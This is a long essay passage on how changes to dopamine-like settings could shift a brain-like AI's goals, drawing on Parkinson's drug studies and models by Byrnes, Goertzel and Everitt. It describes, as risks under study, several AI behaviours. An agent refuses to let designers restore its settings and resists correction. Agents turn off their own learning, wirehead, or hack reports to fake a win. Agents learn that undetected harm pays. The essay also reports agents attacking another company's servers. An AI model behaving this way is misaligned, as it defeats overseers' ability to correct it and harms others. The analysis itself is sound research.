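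Suppose an agent can accept or decline a gamble with an equal chance of winning or losing 1. Declining scores zero, β is 2, and G and N both start at 1. With ρ at 0, the gamble scores zero too, so the agent accepts half the time. If a drug raises ρ to 0.5, the score becomes 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2 and the agent accepts 88 per cent of the time. The agent has learned nothing new, so if the drug wears off before the agent gambles, the acceptance rate returns to 50 per cent.

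Extra dopamine can also affect what the agent learns. Franklin and Frank (2015), in *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty*, explain that it changes how excitable the two kinds of cell are, which affects choice immediately, and that the same shift influences how their connections change after good and bad outcomes. Suppose the drug halves the effect of every negative prediction error, as if it partly filled in the dips in dopamine that follow a loss. V then settles at 1/3 instead of 0, by the arithmetic that applied to unequal gains and losses. G and N depend on the same errors, so to a first approximation

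G = exp(V·α/α_c) and N = exp(−V·α/α_c)

If the actors learn twice as fast as the critic, G rises to 1.95 and N falls to 0.51.

| Moment | ρ | G | N | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First choice on the drug | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| After learning on the drug | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 99.5% |
| First choice after the drug wears off | 0 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 95% |
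| After many gambles without the drug | 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 50% |

Removing the drug restores ρ but does not change G and N. These return to normal only if the agent keeps gambling, because its losses then have their full effect on learning. With a critic learning rate of 0.05, about 14 gambles remove half of the excess in V. If the agent never encounters the gamble again, it keeps the stronger preference indefinitely.

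A change in dopamine could easily alter whether the agent took the gamble because the alternative had a fixed score of zero. It is harder to reverse the ranking of two options that the agent learned about at the same dopamine level. In the approximation above, N is 1/G, so the score rises with G at any ρ between −1 and 1, and the option with the larger G always ranks first. In the simulations by Jaskir and colleagues, scores also increased with the probability of reward whether dopamine was high, balanced or low. High dopamine widened the gap between the scores of options rewarded 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and low dopamine widened the gap between those rewarded 30 and 20 per cent of the time.

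Their extended model, OpAL*, uses this by estimating how often its surroundings as a whole give rewards. Once the estimate is certain enough to place the rate above or below one half, the model sets ρ in proportion to the difference. It also lowers the actors' learning rate as its uncertainty falls, and rescales their prediction errors, because in the original model G and N eventually shrink towards zero. Across a wide range of parameters, OpAL* generally learned to pick the best option faster than a version with ρ fixed at 0, and its advantage grew with the number of options. In these simulations, then, moving the dopamine setting up and down helped the agent pursue the same goal. But an agent's preferences can also become inconsistent when it meets an option in surroundings much richer or poorer than those where it learned about that option, and people show similar inconsistencies.

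A rival model gives dopamine more power over rankings. In the version by Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, G grows only after positive errors and N only after negative ones, and both slowly decay. As a result, G − N follows the average reward and G + N roughly follows how much the reward varies. The score can be rearranged to show both:

Act = β · [(G − N) + ρ·(G + N)]

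Suppose a steady charger always gives 1 and has a G of 1 and an N of 0. An erratic charger gives 0.8 on average and has a G of 1.4 and an N of 0.6. The steady charger ranks first when ρ is 0, but the erratic one ranks first when ρ is above 0.2. If ρ returns to 0 before the agent learns anything more, the steady charger ranks first again. Both models fit experiments in which extra dopamine made people or animals take more risks, but they make different predictions about whether extra dopamine can reverse a choice between two familiar options.

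### New pursuits on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, which gradually impairs movement. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients develop an impulse control disorder, in which they repeatedly fail to resist doing something that harms them or others. The four common kinds involve gambling, buying, sex and eating.

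The largest survey, led by Daniel Weintraub, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. The researchers selected patients at random during clinic visits and interviewed them, with support from a drug manufacturer, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024), a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, reports that about 14 per cent had an impulse control disorder and a third of those had more than one. MDedge, a medical news service, published the figures for each disorder when the team first presented the study.

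| Disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Levodopa seems to carry less risk than dopamine agonists. The review *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* gives Weintraub's figures as 7.2 per cent for patients on levodopa alone, 14.0 per cent for those on an agonist without levodopa and 17.7 per cent for those on both.

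A survey at one moment misses people who develop a disorder later or have already recovered. In France, Jean-Christophe Corvol's team interviewed 411 patients annually for up to five years. Corvol (2019), in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, estimates that 46 per cent of the 306 patients with no disorder at the start would develop one within five years. Witt and colleagues report this figure as applying to patients taking agonists, but it also covers patients who never took one. The estimate was 52 per cent for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent for the rest, though the second figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 30 per cent). Disorders were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment.

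Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients have impulse control disorders depend heavily on where and how researchers look. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found them in only 9 of 217 patients (about 4 per cent) at a Shanghai clinic. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (Tolosa, Ebersbach and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of European volunteers, found that 45 per cent reported at least one such behaviour.

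People who were already inclined to impulsive behaviour are at greater risk. Witt and colleagues list younger age, male sex, depression, anxiety and a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol addiction as risk factors. Men more often develop compulsive sexual behaviour, and women more often develop compulsive eating or buying. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease* adds an impulsive personality before the illness and earlier impulse control disorders. If brain-like agents were similar, it would not be safe to apply a tolerance range measured in one agent to another with the same design but a different history.

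*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes more unusual pursuits, including those of a man who got seven tattoos in six months and planned five more, a woman who began to steal, and patients with an urge to sing the same song over and over.

These people's goals may not have changed. Most already liked food, sex or shopping, and the official description, a failure to resist an impulse, suggests that they still value their savings more than another night at the casino but cannot act on that preference. Yet Witt and colleagues note that the behaviour need not distress patients and can even satisfy them. Patients who now calmly prefer the casino have changed their priorities, but the surveys counted them as having a disorder along with patients who hate their gambling and may still have their old priorities. To tell these groups apart, a researcher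 would have to ask patients before and during treatment to make binding choices in advance, such as whether to limit their own spending next month, and compare their answers.

### When the dose falls

A 63-year-old man described in the review by Zhang and colleagues developed an urge to smoke while taking the agonist pramipexole. The urge disappeared when he stopped taking the drug and came back when he switched to another agonist, ropinirole.

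Recovery is usually slower. Corvol's team followed 30 patients with an impulse control disorder who had stopped taking dopamine agonists. Half no longer had the disorder after a year, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Witt and colleagues put the share still affected after two years at 30 per cent. They also cite an earlier study in which 80 per cent of patients recovered after reducing their dose and all recovered after stopping. No one has run a randomised trial of dose reduction or stopping.

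In an early analysis of the French data, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) found that disorders remained common among patients who had cut their dose, even by more than half. Patients who had stopped completely no longer differed significantly from those who had never taken an agonist. A goal may have persisted in the reduced-dose group after the setting had moved most of the way back, but a simpler explanation is that doctors often cut a dose because the patient has a disorder. The group would then contain many affected people even if reducing the dose helped. A half dose might also still be enough to change a patient's choices. In the OpAL example, the agent accepts the gamble more than half the time at any ρ above zero, without having learned anything.

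Symptoms that persist for a year after a patient stops the drug are stronger evidence of a lasting change, since an effect on choice alone should end soon after the drug has left the body. The learned weights in OpAL would persist in this way, especially in someone who avoids casinos and so never has the losses that would correct them. But other slow changes, such as in the number of dopamine receptors, could produce the same symptoms. Some of these patients might also have had a disorder without the drug. Among 321 newly diagnosed patients in *Different impulse control disorder evolution patterns and white matter microstructural damage*, 17 per cent already had impulse control symptoms at the start of the study.

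Another drug, amantadine, provides evidence that part of the effect is on expression. Witt and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which compulsive gamblers with Parkinson's took amantadine while their agonist dose stayed the same. It stopped or greatly reduced their gambling, beginning as early as the fourth day. That seems too fast for patients to have relearned the value of gambling from new losses. The trial covered only gambling, though, and other reports describe patients who developed an impulse control disorder while taking amantadine.

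Stopping an agonist can also make movement worse, and some patients develop a withdrawal syndrome. For those patients, the guideline recommends the lowest dose they can tolerate, which means they cannot fully return to the old setting.

### What the drugs change in learning

Laboratory tasks suggest that agonists alter more than one part of learning and choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, patients with impulse control disorders learn less from bad outcomes and respond more strongly to rewarding ones, as OpAL would predict if a drug blunted negative prediction errors. They also discount delayed rewards more steeply when taking agonists, which would mean a lower γ in a reinforcement learner. Either change could make a person gamble more. Because gambling offers a chance of winning now and most of its costs come later, patients who underrate losses may behave the same way as those who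 underrate the future.

Jaskir and colleagues used OpAL* to reproduce an experiment in which a dopamine drug made people take more risks, but only on gambles that offered a gain. They simulated this effect by raising ρ alone. Other models might also reproduce it, and Mikhael and Bogacz's model also accounts for the effects of dopamine drugs on risky choices. Fitting learning models to the same patients before, during and after treatment could show which parameters the drug changes and which of those return to their earlier values.

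Dopamine agonists differ in which receptors they favor and how steadily they act, so even the dose is not a single setting. Pramipexole binds about 100 times more strongly to D3 dopamine receptors than to D2 receptors, and ropinirole about 25 times. Both seem to carry a higher risk of impulse control disorders than rotigotine, which patients absorb steadily through a skin patch. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, found a lower risk with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole among patients in Hong Kong. In a French study of 149 patients, *Subcutaneous Apomorphine Infusion Initiation Is Associated with Impulse Control Disorder Attenuation*, symptoms became less common after patients began continuous infusions of apomorphine, another agonist, although their total agonist dose went up. Twenty-three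 patients lost their symptoms and ten developed some. The steadiness of the signal may therefore matter as much as its average level, and none of the three numbers in the maze experiment represents steadiness.

The disease complicates the comparison further because it damages some dopamine pathways more than others, so a dose that restores movement may overstimulate regions that are still fairly healthy. The disease alone does not seem to be the main cause of impulsive and compulsive behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues report that untreated patients show such behaviour about as often as healthy people. They also describe compulsive gambling in people taking aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly activates dopamine receptors. The gambling stopped completely when these people came off the drug.

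Most patients on agonists in Weintraub's survey had none of the four common disorders, and about half of those in the French study could expect to avoid them for five years. The interviews could easily have missed smaller changes in what patients wanted, though. These findings offer an analogy for a brain-like AI, but they don't give a numerical limit on how far its settings can be changed, because nobody knows how many milligrams of pramipexole correspond to a given change in ρ, α or γ.

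Unlike a doctor, the designer of an AI could also save a copy of the agent's value function before changing a setting, and later restore the old setting and the old value function together. In the gambling example, this would immediately return G and N to 1, even if the agent never gambled again. But the agent would also lose any useful desires it had learned since the copy was made.

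## Whether an innate reward system would pull goals back

Suppose a temporary change in a setting leaves the robot at the fork valuing the weak charger at 3.43 instead of 2. It still values the strong charger at 2.43, so its ranking has reversed. After the designer restores the setting, the robot mostly goes left to the weak charger, receives a reward of only 2 each time, and lowers its estimate. With α at 0.1 and β at 5, it ranks the strong charger first again after about 15 trips on average, even if nobody notices the error.

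The same thing might happen in a brain-like AGI. Its steering subsystem would keep issuing the same innate rewards, and its learning subsystem would keep adjusting the agent's desires to fit them. A disturbance could shift the agent's goals, but later experience should bring them back. If this pull were strong, a designer could move the settings outside a tolerance range for a while without lasting goal drift.

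An innate reward system can pull goals back only if the agent keeps learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that most reinforcement learning systems in real use do not. Engineers train them, freeze them, and retrain them when performance drops. In an agent that does keep learning, the reward system pulls goals towards whatever the reward function rewards, including loopholes, which is why Byrnes worries about over-sculpting.

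### What twins and changing fashions show

Byrnes thinks the innate reward system does pull human desires back. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that people soon unlearn a desire unless it captures a real and persistent pattern in the reward function. In *Heritability behaviorism and within lifetime RL*, he contrasts this with a theory in which children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and are then stuck with them for life.

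Byrnes's main evidence is that parenting has little lasting effect on personality. Identical twins who grow up with different families in the same country are about as alike as twins who grow up together. His explanation is that parents might praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, whereas a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts might get that reward 3,000 times a day. He also points to how quickly adults change. For example, most Americans once opposed gay marriage, and hardly anyone had a mobile phone.

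However, we can learn little about neuromodulatory settings from this evidence. Identical twins share the genes that shape their reward functions and those that shape how fast they learn and how steeply they discount the future, so their similarity cannot show what would happen if someone changed one of those settings and left the rewards alone. Personality also includes much more than goals. Byrnes accepts that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who lived among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, the twin would probably have had quite different goals.

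Byrnes suggests that people rarely stay stuck because life keeps "shaking the jar". They move house, change jobs and fall in love, which leads them to try patterns of behaviour they might otherwise never have found. A commenter is less confident, arguing that the range of possible experiences is so large that a lifetime could be too short to reach a distant part of it. An AI that did one job in one place might go through far fewer such changes than a person does.

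### Lasting wants and goals that grow back

Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this. By contrast, the training that makes language models helpful and harmless comes last and is easy to remove.

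Zador says a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere, and cares about the harm if that fact changes what it does. By this definition, the agents in Zador's example of what can go wrong knew that their actions were harmful but did not care. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on when another agent urged it to.

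An innate need such as hunger persists, but it does not determine which goals an animal learns in order to satisfy it. This holds even though the salt-deprived rats showed how abruptly such a need can come to control behaviour. A hungry person may learn to farm, cook or steal, and the hunger will keep returning in each case. If a temporary change in a setting moved an agent from one such goal to another that satisfied the same need equally well, the need would give the agent no reason to return to the first.

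The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, looks for stability in the learned part of the mind. He imagines deleting the explicit statement of a goal from an AI, which would remove the goal entirely if it existed only as a sentence in a prompt. But an honest person's honesty also exists in their habits, their relationships and their memories of how lying has hurt them, and Goertzel expects these to restore it. He says a mind possesses a goal if its ordinary activity restores both the goal and the goal's control over behaviour after damage.

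He pictures a dial that shows how far a mind is from holding its goal securely. Damage and deliberate self-modification raise the reading, and repair lowers it. If the dial starts at zero, each round of changes adds up to 0.2, and repair then removes half of the total, the reading never exceeds 0.4. But if repair removes only 0.1 each time, the reading can climb by 0.1 per round, and the mind can eventually lose the goal even though no single change is larger than before.

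Goertzel has worked out the mathematics but had not yet run the experiments when he wrote. His biological examples, such as kittens that regain sight after losing much of their visual cortex, concern abilities, not goals. He proposes a useful test in which experimenters copy an AI into a sandbox, damage its goal in controlled ways and time the recovery. They could run the same test with a temporary change in α or γ.

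The recovery Goertzel describes could also work against the one Byrnes describes. Innate rewards pull an agent towards what the steering subsystem rewards, whereas regrowth pulls it towards what it already values. Both might pull towards the same goal after a short disturbance, but during a long one the agent's habits and memories would adapt to the new goal, which might then be the one that grows back. For example, someone who has gambled for two years has gambling friends, a usual table and stories about big wins, all of which could help the habit return.

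### When the target moves

The reward system can undo a disturbance only if learning still converges on the same values as before. Changing α or β doesn't alter those values, so apart from chance fluctuations, the robot's estimates still approach 2 and 2.43, provided it keeps visiting both chargers. Changing γ does alter them, even though the chargers give the same rewards. At a γ of 0.8, every trip down the passage moves the robot's estimate for "right" toward only 1.92, so learning shifts its preference away from the strong charger for as long as the setting lasts.

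Strengthening one drive also changes the reward signal itself, and so changes the goals it pulls toward. This may happen in Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists for years. If so, the signal would begin to pull them back toward their old priorities only after they stopped taking the drug, which might be one reason many recover slowly.

A brain-like agent's reward signal might change even if nobody altered its drives, because part of the signal depends on learning. *Social drives 1* illustrates this with an innate detector in the brainstem that can respond to a visible spider, but not to one that a person only believes is behind the sofa. If fear depended only on this detector, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and people would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors can also trigger the innate reaction, so the thought of a hidden spider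 is unpleasant. The same mechanism lets someone enjoy a compliment an hour later, when they realise it was one.

The predictors help an agent react to things its innate detectors cannot register. But if changing a setting alters the predictors, it also alters the rewards that are supposed to correct the agent's desires.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

Byrnes calls this arrangement defer-to-predictor mode. The steering subsystem has no independent information about the hidden spider, so it produces the predicted reaction, and the predictor then learns from a reaction that it caused.

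A simple model shows how this can stop learning. Say p is the predicted reaction, s is the reaction that innate detectors alone would produce, and w is how far the steering subsystem defers to the predictor:

actual reaction = (1 − w)·s + w·p

prediction error = actual reaction − p = (1 − w)·(s − p)

Because the spider is harmless, s is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w at zero, the fear halves in about 7 encounters. With w at 0.9, the error is a tenth as large, so halving the fear takes about 69 encounters. With w at 1, the error is always zero and the fear never fades.

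In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects this to what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior, an expectation so strong that it distorts the experiences that should correct it. Alexander's main example is a phobia of dogs. Meeting a friendly dog should reduce the fear, but the person panics, so the meeting is a bad experience and the fear may even grow.

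Suppose the fear, f, is how bad a person expects a meeting with a dog to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a meeting with a calm dog actually feels as bad as 1.5f − 0.3. Panic makes the meeting worse, and the dog's calmness makes it a little better. The meeting is worse than expected when f is above 0.6, so a fear of 0.7 grows with each meeting while a fear of 0.5 shrinks. This would explain why therapists usually begin with something mild, such as pictures of dogs, and work up to a real one.

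In this example, a brief change in a setting could have a lasting effect. If the change raised the fear from 0.5 to 0.7 and the designer then restored the setting, further meetings with calm dogs would make the fear worse, even though the innate response to dogs had not changed.

Byrnes regards such traps as exceptions. Childhood phobias sometimes persist and regional accents usually do, but he thinks most desires respond to reward throughout life. How often an AGI fell into these traps would depend on how much of its reward function relied on learned predictions. Human social instincts, which Byrnes hopes to imitate in AGI, seem to rely heavily on such predictions.

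### A detector that learns only when people are present

Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary being called Omega, who offers him a series of buttons that harm distant aliens in exchange for some benefit, and nobody will ever find out. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, and the benefit would be a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, but he argues that an AGI punished only for bad behaviour someone noticed would gradually learn that undetected bad behaviour is good, because it would keep bringing benefits.

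*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches how the brain might avoid learning this lesson. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person by switching on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A predictor learns which thoughts go with this flag and comes to switch it on by itself, so thinking about an absent friend in pain can be as unpleasant as seeing a friend in pain.

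If the predictor kept learning when nobody was around, it would soon stop responding to thoughts of absent friends, because no faces or voices accompany those thoughts. Byrnes proposes that the brain prevents this by setting the predictor's learning rate to zero unless a person is present. When nobody is present, the predictor still works but does not update.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he feels "pretty good" about the control of learning rates, but calls his detailed account of compassion more speculative. A commenter on *Perils* doubts that compassion explains much. The commenter guesses that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing Omega's buttons, and that most good behaviour comes from needing other people and fearing punishment. Byrnes largely agrees, and claims only that some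 people are kind even when nobody could catch them, which shows that such a reward function is possible.

Byrnes does not discuss what would happen if someone loosened this gate on learning, so what follows is an inference from his model. Suppose a change in α lets the predictor learn at a rate of 0.01 when nobody is present. Each thought of an absent person would then remove 1 per cent of the remaining response to such thoughts, and half of the response would be gone after 69 thoughts. The agent would not feel that anything was missing, because the response is part of what produces the reward.

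Restoring α would close the gate again and preserve the loss. Meeting people would retrain the predictor, but if the predictor had learned to distinguish people in the room from people elsewhere, this might restore only the response to people in the room. The agent could then be kind to anyone it met and indifferent to everyone else. A test that made the agent choose between helping and harming someone present would not reveal the change.

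The outcome would also depend on how the gate works. If the steering subsystem closes it by setting the learning rate α to zero, doubling every learning rate in the brain leaves it closed, because twice zero is zero, but adding 0.01 to every rate opens it. If the steering subsystem instead blocks the error signal, neither change opens the gate. Byrnes mentions both mechanisms and wonders whether acetylcholine carries the learning-rate signal. A designer could avoid the problem by multiplying learning rates instead of adding to them.

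### How much morality comes from culture

If innate reactions supply most of morality, protecting the steering subsystem would do much to protect an agent's moral goals. A commenter on *Perils* argues that people learn much of their morality from culture. Before the 18th century, hardly anyone objected to slavery, though many saw slaves suffer every day. Very few had thought of utilitarian concern for all strangers either, an idea the commenter believes came partly from deliberate reasoning. The commenter thinks people who now feel this concern strongly have absorbed the idea into their world-models so thoroughly that it has changed what they value.

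Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, which is why they copy the habits of those they admire. He also argues that moral movements draw on feelings people already have. For example, compassion motivates people to help distant strangers, but no movement campaigns over whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves. He adds that xenophobia draws on innate feelings too, and that the values people end up with may be "underdetermined".

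Both sides may accept that much the same innate rewards have supported both slavery and its abolition, which weakens the case for a strong pull. If an agent's goals drift, those rewards cannot by themselves return it to one particular morality. People also have laws, books and family disapproval to correct them. An AGI with human-like instincts might need something similar, and a change in its neuromodulatory settings could affect whom it admired and therefore whose values it copied.

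### Experiences that would correct the agent

The robot recovered from overrating the weak charger in about 15 trips because it kept visiting that charger and finding out what it was worth. If the disturbance had instead made it underrate the strong charger by the same amount, valuing it at 1.0 instead of 2.43, recovery would have been much slower. With the weak charger valued at 2, the robot would at first choose the strong one less than 1 per cent of the time. It would still need 12 visits to correct the mistake, but making those visits would take about 330 trips on average. Reward therefore corrects a misplaced attraction much faster than a misplaced aversion.

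People often avoid corrective experiences because they find them unpleasant. In Byrnes's account, compassion makes another person's suffering painful to think about, which gives people a reason to help but also a reason to look away. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking, and suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy imagining that others would admire them for it.

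An agent that understands its own learning can also avoid an experience because it would change its desires, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. In *Reward Function Design*, he notes that some people alter the rewards themselves. Disulfiram makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. Someone who takes either drug is acting on present desires to overrule the innate reward system, rather than being pulled back by it.

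### An agent that can change its own settings

Drugs alter a brain crudely, but an AGI might be able to edit its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what idealised agents would do with this ability in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each agent has a utility function, which scores how good each course of events is, and can replace either that function or its policy at any time.

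Suppose the robot can lower its own γ from 0.9 to 0.8, which would make it turn left at the fork. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, predicts its future behaviour correctly and judges it by its current goals. Turning left is worth 2 by those goals and turning right is worth 2.43, so a realistic robot leaves γ alone. An ignorant agent assumes it will behave the same way however it modifies itself. It expects 2.43 whether or not it lowers γ, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident.

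A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues proved that it does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and it then has no reason to win at chess. They also proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless modifications. Every later version will act just as well by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches.

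These theorems assume perfect planners that know exactly what each modification would do. They also leave open whether a realistic agent would tamper with the information it receives, for example by hacking the chessboard program so that it reports a win. A brain-like AGI would plan less perfectly, but it would judge plans by its current desires. If it understood itself well enough, it should behave more like the realistic agent than the hedonistic one, as people do when they refuse addictive drugs.

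A realistic agent is safe only if its original goals are good, since it will resist anyone who tries to correct them. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring, if learning would change its goals or exploring would reduce its reward. For a brain-like agent, that could mean setting the value function's α to zero and raising β. Raising β would weaken the pull of the innate rewards, and setting α to zero would end it.

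A temporary change can also become permanent if the robot gains control of its own settings before the change is reversed. Suppose the designer lowers the robot's γ to 0.8 for an afternoon, and the robot gains control during that time. It now values left at 2 and right at 1.92. Restoring γ would make it turn right, so it refuses, even though the difference is only 0.08. Byrnes makes a similar point about plans to edit the reward function or copy the agent elsewhere. The reward system can correct the desire behind such a plan only after the agent has carried it out, which may be too late.

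An agent might not protect all its desires equally. One commenter on *Perils* gives the example of someone whose quickest route to work passes through a foul-smelling passage. Wearing a mask solves the problem and doesn't conflict with the person's dislike of the smell, which concerns only what they smell at the time. But a goal about the distant future gives an agent a reason against any plan that would remove that goal. If an AGI's compassion resembled the dislike of the smell, the agent might switch it off to make its long-term projects easier.

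Byrnes's point about people growing older and wiser suggests that the tendency to protect one's desires is not absolute. At 18, Goertzel was sure he would never have children because they would distract him from research, but he now has five and still does research.

The commenter who raised the smelly passage doubts that this will carry over to minds far more intelligent than ours, because ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, once looked for a design that would stably accept correction, but the commenter says they failed because it was harder than expected.
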